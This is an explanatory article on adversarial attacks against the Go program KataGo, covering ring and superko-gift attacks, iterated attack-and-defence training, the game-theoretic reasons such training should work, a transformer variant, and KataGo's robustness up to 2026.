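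The result is good evidence that KataGo's network can represent very unusual fights if it trains on enough games that contain them. It is weaker evidence that self-play would have found the right moves unaided, because people had chosen many of the starting positions partly by knowing which lines were worth exploring. Wu says it is an open question whether a program trained only from the original position would explore enough to avoid getting stuck. He also spent most of a week's training on one position and its continuations, whereas a ring of stones can appear anywhere on the board in a vast number of forms.

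### Supplying rings to the main training run

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the original cyclic attack. Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and he added those too. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary, which had won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, stopped winning.

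Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, then tested whether the repaired networks could withstand adversaries trained against them. They used the same victim-play method as before, but mostly fine-tuned an existing adversary instead of starting from random weights, which takes much less computation.

Tseng and colleagues first attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had trained for a year on supplied positions containing rings. A fine-tuned cyclic adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary had to rely on a narrow one. They found a second attack, which involves no ring and exploits a move that gives away two stones.

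Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May both attacks had practically stopped working, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the May network. This new adversary built larger, elongated rings.

| Attack | KataGo's visits | Win rate against the December 2023 network | Win rate against the May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
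| Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Larger rings | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

The December network had not encountered the larger rings before either, and it lost to them in about a third of games. So the weakness was probably there all along, and the earlier adversary had exploited a different one. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary won 75% of its games against the May network. Training it, including all the earlier adversaries it was built from, took about 9% as much computation as training KataGo, and its win rate was still rising when the team stopped the run. A human expert reproduced the attack.

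This is a much better result for the defence than the original 97%, but KataGo at 65,536 visits is far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues estimate that these networks are already superhuman at 64 visits. More search also helps KataGo less against the strongest adversaries than against a copy of itself, so the remaining losses are not only due to a lack of ordinary playing strength.

### The gift attack

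In the other attack, KataGo makes a move that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. Normally KataGo could immediately capture one stone in return. But the adversary has set up the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which a rule called positional superko forbids. Without the recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, calls KataGo's sacrifice inexplicable. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of its inputs marks moves that the rule forbids. The sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, and a human player would connect the stones instead.

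Wu thinks, plausibly, that the network has learned that shapes like the one in the attack are safe, but has not learned the rare exception. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Such shapes come up in ordinary games, but usually after a different order of moves, so that the recapture is legal and the shape is harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in the attack positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The input for illegal moves may not help much, because the recapture becomes illegal only after KataGo has given the stones away.

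The gift attack therefore closely resembles the error at F in the small game tree, where the evaluator gave a rare losing position the same rating as a large class of similar positions. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so longer searches find it fairly easily. The attack works at 512 visits but loses most of its effect when KataGo searches much more, whereas the rings still beat KataGo at 65,536 visits. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions, although this adversary wins few games against them. The adversary probably specialised in leading one particular network into the trap.

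### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Supplying positions by hand means waiting for somebody to find the next weakness, so Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network, which had no training on rings, and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they first trained the KataGo network, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength. Then they froze the network and trained the adversary until it won most of its games again or used up its share of the computing budget. They repeated this nine times.

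The training improved the victims' defence. With 16 or more visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, and at 256 visits it soon won more than 95% of those games. It rarely won all of them, even against an adversary that a human amateur would beat. The training also made the victims somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original network won 66% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits, but the final victim was still clearly superhuman.

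No victim trained against the ninth adversary, so its games against the final victim test the defence. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries that had no contact with the intermediate victims. One leaves many of its own stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on the next move. The other begins the game by passing several times.

| Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation, relative to the victim's |
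|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Passing | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Passing | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

(The victim's total includes the cost of the adversaries it trained against.)

All three attacks use rings. The atari adversary leads KataGo to connect parts of its ring with bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones facing each other across a gap. These are usually secure, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the player takes the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo completes the connection, which leaves the ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. KataGo could have escaped by capturing any of several loose stones.

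The adversaries searched with 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victim's 512. This doesn't explain their success, because the atari adversary won 13% of its games with no search.

The adversaries' low win rates at 4,096 visits are the most encouraging result in the table. The original network lost 97% of games to its first adversary at that setting, so nine rounds of training must have made successful attacks harder to find. But the ninth adversary found one that still worked at 65,536 visits, even though it had trained only against victims with up to 512. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which adversaries would carry over to longer searches. The atari adversary's progress had stalled when they stopped training it, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred days of computing before it suddenly found a strategy that beat long searches.

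### Why repeated best responses should work

The alternation between attack and defence resembles methods that provably find unexploitable play. Game theorists call the oldest of them fictitious play. George Brown proposed it in 1951. Suppose an attacker has $m$ possible strategies, a defender has $n$, and $A_{ij}$ is the attacker's average result when strategy $i$ meets strategy $j$. Let $\bar x_t$ and $\bar y_t$ be the frequencies with which the attacker and the defender have used each strategy in the first $t$ rounds. In the next round, they choose

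$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i\,(A\bar y_t)_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j\,(\bar x_t^{\top}A)_j.$$

In fictitious play, each player picks the best response to everything the other has done so far. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the frequencies of the players' moves approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Responding to the whole history matters because players who answer only the latest move in rock-paper-scissors cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. In fictitious play, the long-run frequencies of the three moves approach one third each.

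Convergence can be extremely slow. Robinson's argument gives an error bound that shrinks in proportion to

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}.$$

With ten strategies on each side, halving this bound takes $2^{18}$ (about 262,000) times as many rounds. Convergence is usually much faster in practice, but there is no useful guarantee for a game with as many strategies as Go.

The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids listing every strategy in advance. It starts with a few strategies for each player and finds the equilibrium of the smaller game limited to those strategies. Then it looks for each player's best response among all the strategies in the full game and adds any that does better. It repeats these steps until neither player can improve.

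When the process stops, the players' current mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game. Let $v$ be the value of the small game. The process stops when no attack in the full game gets more than $v$ against the defender's current mixture and no defence concedes less than $v$ to the attacker's current mixture, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a finite game it must eventually stop, because each step before then adds at least one new strategy and there are only finitely many to add.

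Suppose a victim's only weaknesses are two kinds of ring. The first adversary finds one kind, and the victim learns to defend against it. The second kind is now the best attack, so the next adversary finds that. Once the victim has trained on both, it has no weakness left, and the process ends after two rounds. Perfect play in Go would have no weaknesses, so the defender doesn't need to randomise between strategies, as it would in poker.

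For this to work, the adversary must find the second kind of ring whenever it exists, and the victim must learn the new defence without losing the old one. In the experiment, the victim mostly did so. Its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, much like the averaging in fictitious play, and the win rates show no sign that attack and defence were cycling through the same strategies.

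The adversary made slow progress in rounds five, six and eight, and did poorly once its victim searched with 16 visits or more. The ninth adversary later beat all of those victims, even at high visit counts, so they had probably looked robust only because the earlier adversaries got stuck in training. A failed attack by a trained neural network may only mean that the training went badly, whereas a failed attack by an exact best response would prove that the defence is sound.

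The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took the equivalent of 282 days on a single V100 graphics processor, an average of 31 days per defence. Training the adversaries took 5,114 days, about 18 times as much, or an average of 568 per attack. At that rate, a hundred attacks would take more computation than the entire training of the May 2024 KataGo network.

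### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had tried something similar on a large scale with AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained a league of programs rather than one victim and one adversary. The main agents played against themselves and against frozen copies of other league members. Other programs, called exploiters, could succeed by finding a single weakness, even if they otherwise played poorly. Some exploiters trained mostly against the current main agents, and others against the whole league.

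A main agent met the opponents that gave it trouble more often. If it beat an opponent with probability $p$, the league could weight that opponent by

$$(1-p)^k,$$

where a larger $k$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With $k = 2$, an opponent that wins half its games gets 25 times the weight of one that wins a tenth of them. DeepMind kept adding frozen copies to the league, so a main agent that forgot how to stop an old attack would start losing to it and then meet it more often.

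AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. This shows that a population of exploiters can work alongside strong play in a very large game, but not that it removes every weakness. In a Jane Street post, Wu suggests that the failings that kept AlphaStar from clearly superhuman play resemble the blind spots of Go programs. He suspects both come from fragile networks and too little exploration of certain strategies.

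DeepMind also helped keep the league varied by periodically resetting exploiters to a network trained on human games, so they could start again from a broad range of human strategies. In the Go experiment, each adversary continued from the previous one, which probably kept it close to attacks it had already learned. Tseng and colleagues mention PSRO, a version of double oracle that trains neural networks as its best responses, as a promising method for Go. They did not test it, and it would still depend on finding good adversaries with a reasonable amount of compute.

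### Replacing the convolutional network

The third repair changed KataGo's network instead of its training games. If convolution makes the network count a ring's liberties more than once, a different structure might avoid the error. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and, in each layer, lets every patch receive information directly from every other. It should therefore detect more easily that a chain of stones closes on itself.

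The team trained the transformer from scratch on its own self-play games. At 65,536 visits it reached ninth place on the KGS Go server and won two of three games against professionals. It was weaker than KataGo, but strong enough that general weakness alone does not explain its mistakes with rings.

The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. This adversary loses to human beginners, so it could hardly have won those games by playing well. A fine-tuned adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also built an 11×11 position by hand in which the transformer misjudged a ring, even though information has a shorter distance to travel on a small board.

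Training the adversary took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer it attacked, though most of that went into the original adversary. The transformer had trained for only 563 days of computing, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much computing it would take to attack a transformer trained for as long as KataGo.

The transformer's vulnerability shows that convolution isn't necessary for the error. A small convolutional network trained with a similar procedure was also vulnerable to the new adversary, so the adversary wasn't exploiting something peculiar to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original attack early in training, and further training made them stronger players but no less vulnerable. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust.

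Changing the architecture can help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* combines convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 games by the original adversary, this hybrid lowered the average squared error from 2.58 to 1.07 and the measured probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The hybrid made far fewer confident mistakes. But if the ratings run from -1 to +1, as they usually do, its average error was still slightly higher than the 1 that a network would get by rating every decided position 0.

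### Too little data, narrow attacks or poor generalisation

Wu attributed the original weakness to self-play producing too few rings. The repairs partly support this, but the number of rings can't be the whole problem. Training on a kind of ring in even a fraction of a percent of its games was usually enough to stop KataGo losing to it. In the nine-round experiment, however, the victim played 18% of its games against an adversary trying to build rings, more than 200 times the share Wu started with, and still lost to new ones.

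All the games in each round were against one adversary, however, and each adversary mostly exploited one kind of ring, so the victim saw many rings of only a few kinds. The first round's adversary built a small living group inside the ring. The second built a very large group, and several later ones used small groups. The seventh and eighth relied on ko, a shape in which the players could keep recapturing single stones if the rules allowed it. By the ninth round, the adversary was using a compact diamond shape.

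There may be hundreds of kinds of ring. Rings can differ in size, eye, liberties, connections, the safety of the stones inside and the role of any ko. With three options for each of these six features, there are $3^6 = 729$ combinations.

The number of rounds needed depends on how much the victim's training on one kind of error also corrects the others. Suppose each round repairs the kind the adversary exploited, plus a fixed share of the remaining kinds.

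| Share of the other kinds repaired per round | Kinds still misjudged after nine rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 720 |
| 10% | 277 |
| 30% | 27 |
| 50% | Fewer than 1 |

The model is crude, since some rings are easier to force than others and the victim may learn part of a defence. But it shows why more data and better generalisation are partly interchangeable. Nine narrow adversaries would be plenty if KataGo transferred half of what it learned to other rings, but far too few if it transferred only a tenth.

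People generalise much better here. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can stop the ring attacks practically every time, because the stones inside the ring have few liberties and the defender can capture them before losing the ring. The same defence works against all the variants, whatever their shapes. The victims seem to have learned something more specific each time. Beating the first eight adversaries did not prepare them for the ninth, which a human player would hardly distinguish from the others.

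Wu gives an example of how a rule from ordinary positions can fail. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is probably false, meaning the player will eventually have to fill it in. In a looped group called a two-headed dragon, two eyes can look false by this rule and still keep the group alive. Beginners get this wrong too, but usually understand it after one explanation. This rule alone can't explain the cyclic attack, because it would make a network underrate the ring's safety, whereas KataGo overrates it. But the example makes it plausible that a network would carry over several such rules from ordinary groups to rings, where they no longer hold.

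The previous section proposed separating these causes by training a network on many kinds of ring and testing how it judges new ones. The nine-round experiment is a small version of that test. Some of the training probably carried over, because the two new adversaries could not beat the final victim at 4,096 visits, but much of it did not, because the ninth adversary could still win. A conclusive test would need far more kinds of ring than eight adversaries produced, with positions chosen for variety rather than for success against one victim.

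I think poor generalisation is the main problem and makes the other two more serious. Ordinary fights also come in countless forms, but self-play supplies millions of them, so KataGo can handle them without learning a simple general rule. Rings are too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn them this way, and the adversaries that produce more of them produce only one narrow kind at a time.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

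KataGo has improved a lot since these tests. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games since late 2020. The main run moved to a larger type of network in May 2024, and a still larger one, released in April 2026, now has the highest reliable rating and generates some of the self-play games. These ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they measure relative strength in ordinary play but would barely reflect a weakness that all the networks share and none exploits.

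KataGo has also adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they give stronger analysis at about the same speed and make fewer errors in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results for rings. The earlier transformer was much weaker and had trained on far fewer games, so its failure does not show how the new networks would do, but it is a good reason not to assume that the new architecture has fixed the problem.

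There don't seem to be any published attacks on the 2026 networks, so their robustness is unknown. The strongest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked, from May 2024, lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because liberties, eyes and kos can combine in so many ways that he expects the network will always misjudge some large rings.
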